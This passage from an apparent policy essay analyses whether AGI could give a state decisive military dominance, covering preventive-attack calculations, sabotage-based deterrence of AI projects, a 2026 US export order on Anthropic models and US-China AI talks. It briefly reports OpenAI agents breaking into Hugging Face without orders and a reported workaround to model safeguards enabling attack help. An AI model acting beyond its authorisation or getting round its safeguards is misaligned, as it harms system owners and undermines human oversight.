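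Many defences also can't be beaten by a clever trick. Troops can spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, and even the best plan an AGI could find for defeating them might take a lot of resources. A newly deployed military AGI might also have strange blind spots, as current models do, and an enemy would look for them.

Weisiger thinks speed matters more but creates its own problems. Any machine that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and sensors. How fast it could replace them would limit what it could do. AGI would not make occupation easy either. Weisiger doubts that a perfectly worded message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks people who suspected AGI propaganda might resist harder.

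A supporter of the dominance doctrine can reply that these arguments assume opponents are roughly equal in ability and have time to adapt. Suppose a commander hides a missile in one of two tunnels, and the enemy can search only one. If the commander picks a tunnel at random, the missile has a 50 percent chance of surviving, however brilliant the enemy is. If the enemy invents a sensor that searches both tunnels at once, the missile has no chance, and choosing at random no longer helps. Superintelligence would be most dangerous as an inventor of such sensors.

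Ukraine and Russia have had years to develop jammers, fibre-optic drones and nets, each in response to a weapon they could study. An army that faced five unfamiliar weapons in the same week might lose before it understood any of them. Weisiger partly accepts this, since he says the Iraq War showed that an unprepared army should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent.

I think the reply seriously weakens Weisiger's case as it applies to countries without nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for nuclear powers, because they can do much of their adapting in advance. A submarine crew already at sea, with orders for what to do if they lose contact, does not need to understand a new weapon to retaliate after surviving it.

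### Inventions nobody has thought of

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he uses the question to discount the threat from superintelligence. They answer that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They also compare people who wonder whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

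The history of nuclear weapons gives this answer some support. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and, as Aschenbrenner recounts, could not convince anyone that it mattered. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and seven years later the United States had a nuclear bomb. A careful military planner in 1930 who listed the ways one aircraft might destroy a city would almost certainly have left out the nuclear bomb.

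Nobody can rule out an invention that disarms a nuclear power, but it is much harder to say how likely one is. If there were ten possible inventions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of disarming a nuclear power, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40 percent. If each had a 0.5 percent chance, the total would be about 5 percent. There is no evidence for choosing between these per-invention chances, and the number ten is just as arbitrary.

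The inventions' chances of success would not be independent either, because every invention would face the same tests of coverage, reliability and speed. The standard for passing depends on the rival's forces, so we can know it without knowing what the invention is.

Unknown inventions could also help defenders. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects. A state a few months behind in AI would also be inventing things, and would only need to keep a few warheads safe. On present evidence, an invention that brings total dominance seems unlikely but well worth watching for. It would become more likely if one state's lead in AI began to grow.

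### Early signs

Preparations for such a weapon would probably be secret, so the first public signs would come from AI research and industry. The table lists measurements that would make Aschenbrenner's argument more or less believable.

| Measurement | More believable if | Less believable if |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in AI research productivity per point on Epoch's index | It passes about 15 percent | It stays near 9 percent |
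| AI progress when a lab stops adding staff and chips | It speeds up | It slows |
| Research that AI improves most | New model designs, which are slow to check | Faster code, which is quick to check |
| Leader's advantage over open-weight models | It grows to years | It stays at a few months |
| Time needed to build factories and field weapons | It falls sharply | Only prototypes arrive sooner |

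AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The group found no public data on how much computing power the labs use to run AI systems that do research.

Even good data on AI progress could mislead governments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI progress with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger total effect in the next generation of models. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. A government that watched only test scores might therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion, or mistake the gains from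 a year of heavy spending on chips for one.

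## What states do when they believe the claim

Governments have to decide how to respond to a rival's AI project before anyone knows whether it will produce a decisive weapon. Leaders who expect one may race to build it first, cut off exports, threaten sabotage, or attack, even if the weapon later proves impossible.

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too and everyone ends up worse off. The fear can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They add that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s,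 though it never did so.

### When a lagging state attacks

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B lags. B values its independence at 100 and thinks there is a probability $q$ that A's project will end that independence. If B waits, its expected loss is $100q$. A cyberattack on A's data centres would halve the probability but add 10 to B's expected loss through retaliation and the risk of war. A missile attack would cut the probability by 90 percent but add 30. The table shows B's expected loss from each choice.

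| B's estimate of $q$ | Wait | Cyberattack | Missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | **10** | 15 | 31 |
| 30 percent | 30 | **25** | 33 |
| 70 percent | 70 | 45 | **37** |

More generally, if an action costs $c$ and removes a share $s$ of the danger, and B would lose $L$ under A's domination, acting is better than waiting when

$$s\,q\,L > c$$

With these numbers, B waits if $q$ is below 20 percent, sabotages A's project if $q$ is between 20 and 50 percent, and fires missiles if $q$ is above 50 percent.

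B acts on its own estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently. If A thinks its project has a 5 percent chance of producing dominance and B thinks 30 percent, the cyberattack will take A by surprise.

A can make an attack less likely by convincing B that it would use its power gently. If B expected to lose only 50, it would not sabotage the project until $q$ passed 40 percent. But A can also prompt an earlier attack by trying to protect itself. Suppose A starts burying its data centres, so that from next year a cyberattack would remove only 10 percent of the danger. After this year, sabotage would never be worthwhile, so B has a reason to act now.

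### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for turning B's incentive into a deterrent. If every state expects its rivals to disable a bid for AI dominance, no state should attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A rival could start by spying, then secretly disrupt a model's training, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the site only if all that failed. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site before it opened.

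For MAIM to work, states must see one another's projects and be able to tell an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. The lagging state must also believe that it would lose its independence if the leader's project succeeded, while the leader must believe that its rival would attack and that it could not protect the project in time.

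Secrecy makes the second belief harder to create. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few signs, because these cause less diplomatic trouble. But training a model often goes wrong even without an attack. If a company blamed a successful attack on faulty software, it would try again, and its government would not learn that a rival was prepared to use force.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

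$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give a result of 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent.

Delaney finds the strategic logic behind the second claim strong, but thinks China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin such attacks. He lists other reasons for doubt, including that China might fear retaliation or expect to copy American advances quickly enough to stay safe. There is also no clear red line. The United States could enlarge its data centres and models a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. But he argues that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

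MAIM also creates a problem for computer security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should not want American labs to have the strongest possible protection, because rivals need to be able to watch the projects and disrupt them by cyberattack. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models. A lab could in principle be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence, though that level would be hard to aim for, especially as AI makes criminals better at breaking in.

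### Riding it out

Mueller, who argued that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AI, wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for RAND with Frelinger (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their strategy would neither win the race nor slow it down. Its priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes.

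In the two-state example, a lagging state that could ride out whatever the leader invented would have a lower $q$ and less reason to attack. If the leader's data centres could survive sabotage, $s$ would be lower, which would also make an attack less attractive. MAIM depends on a high $s$, so the two strategies conflict on how well data centres should be protected.

Rideout requires less agreement between rivals than MAIM does, because each state can improve its own resilience. But the United States would have to notice new weapons early enough to counter them, and China would have to see enough American resilience to conclude that a surprise attack would fail. The strategy would not work if the first state to build AGI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage, since no countermeasure would arrive in time. It could also frighten a rival, because stronger data centres help a state survive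 an attack but also protect a bid for dominance.

### Racing to keep a democratic lead

Others think the United States and its allies should try to win. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for something similar. That year Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991".

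Their best argument is that restraint by democracies would not stop an authoritarian government from building a decisive weapon. If China is racing regardless, their restraint would only change who builds it first.

Washington therefore mainly has to observe China's intentions and the true size of its own lead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could create the competition it wants to win if it starts racing. The strategy also requires Chinese leaders to believe either that they can still catch up or that they would be safe under American dominance. If they believed neither, they would be in B's position.

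Racing could fail because the other side wins, because China steals the models or attacks the project, or because the leader loses control of what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the proposed Manhattan Project as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and easy to strike. A large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, so it would be hard to keep secret.

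### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon and that governments know it, so Katzke and Futerman ask why China would let the United States finish building it. China might hold back if it did not understand the danger, but the paper assumes that it does. It might hold back if the project were secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

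Even a race that ended without a war or a loss of control could go badly for the winner. People who controlled a system able to defeat every foreign army would also have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, which undermines the case for racing to defend democracy.

They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose a government gives mutual restraint a value of 4, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 1. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability $p$, restraint is better when

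$$4p + (1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above one half. Inspections that raised $p$ from 40 to 60 percent could therefore stop the race.

If the top two values are swapped, so that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, racing is better by one point whatever $p$ is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it. Katzke and Futerman disagree with the advocates of racing largely about which of these games the powers are playing. A leader who thinks AI will be easy to control, and trusts his own government with it, will prefer winning to sharing.

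Inspectors would also need to be able to recognise a dangerous project. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. This seems optimistic, since companies now sell access to their most powerful models as ordinary products. Delaney thinks AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. If inspectors could not tell a dangerous project from a commercial one, $p$ might stay below one half.

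### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly treated two commercial AI models like sensitive military technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

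Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Mayer Brown, a law firm, adds that an American company had reportedly told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users unrestricted help with finding software flaws and writing attacks.

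The Commerce Department had never controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code. Since 2009 it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Outsiders had trouble judging the legal arguments at first because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out.

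On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained fully restricted. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

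A government that considered Mythos a decisive weapon would probably not have allowed worldwide access again so soon. The episode is better evidence that officials will act quickly, on uncertain legal grounds, when they fear a rival might gain from a model. Beijing probably also learned from it that Washington saw military value in Mythos, which can raise a rival's estimate of $q$.

### Controls on chips

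American restrictions on AI chips have lasted much longer. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get with an American licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where companies can rent computing power without buying chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

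The case for chip controls is that chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and restrict their sale more easily than it can restrict an idea. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and know where each one is.

The chip controls may help preserve the American lead, but they could also make sabotage more attractive to China. Delaney argues that China might not bother to attack if it expected to catch up by stealing American models. With too few chips to run those models, it might stay behind even after stealing them.

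### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments began formal talks about AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first exchange during trade negotiations in New York, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

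*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which are almost the same except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name therefore does not mean that the two governments agreed on anything about superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

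The incident channel could make a mistaken war less likely. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a runaway AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face without orders. But a state that practised MAIM could also use the channel to report its own sabotage as an accident.

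The channel also needs rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a separate event that September's modest results might be close to the most that the relationship allows.

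Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, so AI could not launch an operation by itself. That is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. Neither side has explained how it would check compliance, and the agreement would not stop either from developing more powerful AI.

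The governments scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place as planned. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or trying to change its regime, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) in The Korea Times. Such statements are meant to lower $L$, the loss a rival expects from American dominance. But Colby also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, and no American official can bind a future government that has a decisive weapon.

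### Chinese views

Chinese officials have mostly discussed AI as something countries should manage together. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Beijing on 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked American visitors for more cooperation on science and AI. Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*, reports that he also objected to defining security too broadly, a complaint that presumably covers American technology controls.

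Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a more detailed agenda from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account recommends that the two countries first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. It also calls for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for other countries to have a say. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had proposed something similar, an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

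None of these statements describes AI as a decisive weapon. They are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since a government worried about such a weapon would have good reasons to keep its discussions private. Delaney says influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt would keep $q$ low and make an attack less likely. It could also leave Beijing unprepared, and a government that suddenly discovers it is far behind may act rashly.

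Chinese strategists care about keeping a second-strike capability. Katzke and Futerman report that these strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which both powers remain vulnerable even though one has the larger arsenal. An American project that seemed likely to reveal the locations of China's submarines or mobile launchers might therefore alarm Beijing more than a better chatbot would, whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence.

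### Shared dangers and biological weapons

Great powers have reasons to cooperate against small groups even while they compete with each other. A government can tell whether a measure serves cooperation or competition by asking whether it would welcome the same measure from its rival. The United States would welcome Chinese action to stop a terrorist group from getting a dangerous model, but not a Chinese embargo on materials that American chipmakers need.

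Hendrycks and colleagues make this distinction too, but they awkwardly group small pariah states with terrorist groups as "rogue actors". They say all nations have an interest in keeping AI from these actors, yet the great powers do not agree on which states are pariahs. China has a defence treaty with North Korea, for example, so it may not support chip controls aimed at Pyongyang.

Biological weapons should be the easiest subject for cooperation. An outbreak in one country could soon reach the other, and a contagious disease is a poor tool for conquest. Bessent has named the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic for the dialogue.

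China and the United States would both benefit from screening orders for synthetic DNA. If Chinese suppliers refused to make parts of a dangerous virus for an unknown customer, Americans would be safer, and screening by American suppliers would protect people in China in the same way. Neither government would lose much military power, because a state weapons programme could make its own DNA. The experts who estimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic thought that screening, combined with safeguards on models, would remove most of the danger added by AI. Early warning of outbreaks would also help both countries.

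Testing AI models together is harder. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which information is dangerous, and a rival's weapons scientists might learn something from a shared list of questions. The US government faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff could use. The two countries could still exchange methods, such as how to run a laboratory trial with novices, and keep the sensitive questions to themselves.

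Limiting scientists' access to AI is closer to a measure against a rival. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and research on a dangerous virus may be meant for a vaccine, a weapon or both. If the United States denied a Chinese military institute access to a frontier model, the denial might slow a weapons programme, but it might also delay a medicine. China would be unlikely to accept American judgements about which Chinese laboratories deserved help.

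Open-weight models pose the hardest problem. A ban on publishing models with dangerous biological skills would make it harder for terrorists to run one without safeguards, which Washington and Beijing should both want. But several leading Chinese companies publish their models, while most of the best American ones are closed, so the ban would hurt China more. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was using bioterrorism as an excuse to hold back Chinese competitors. Washington might have to offer something in return, such as looser export controls on chips, and the two governments would then be bargaining over the AI race itself.
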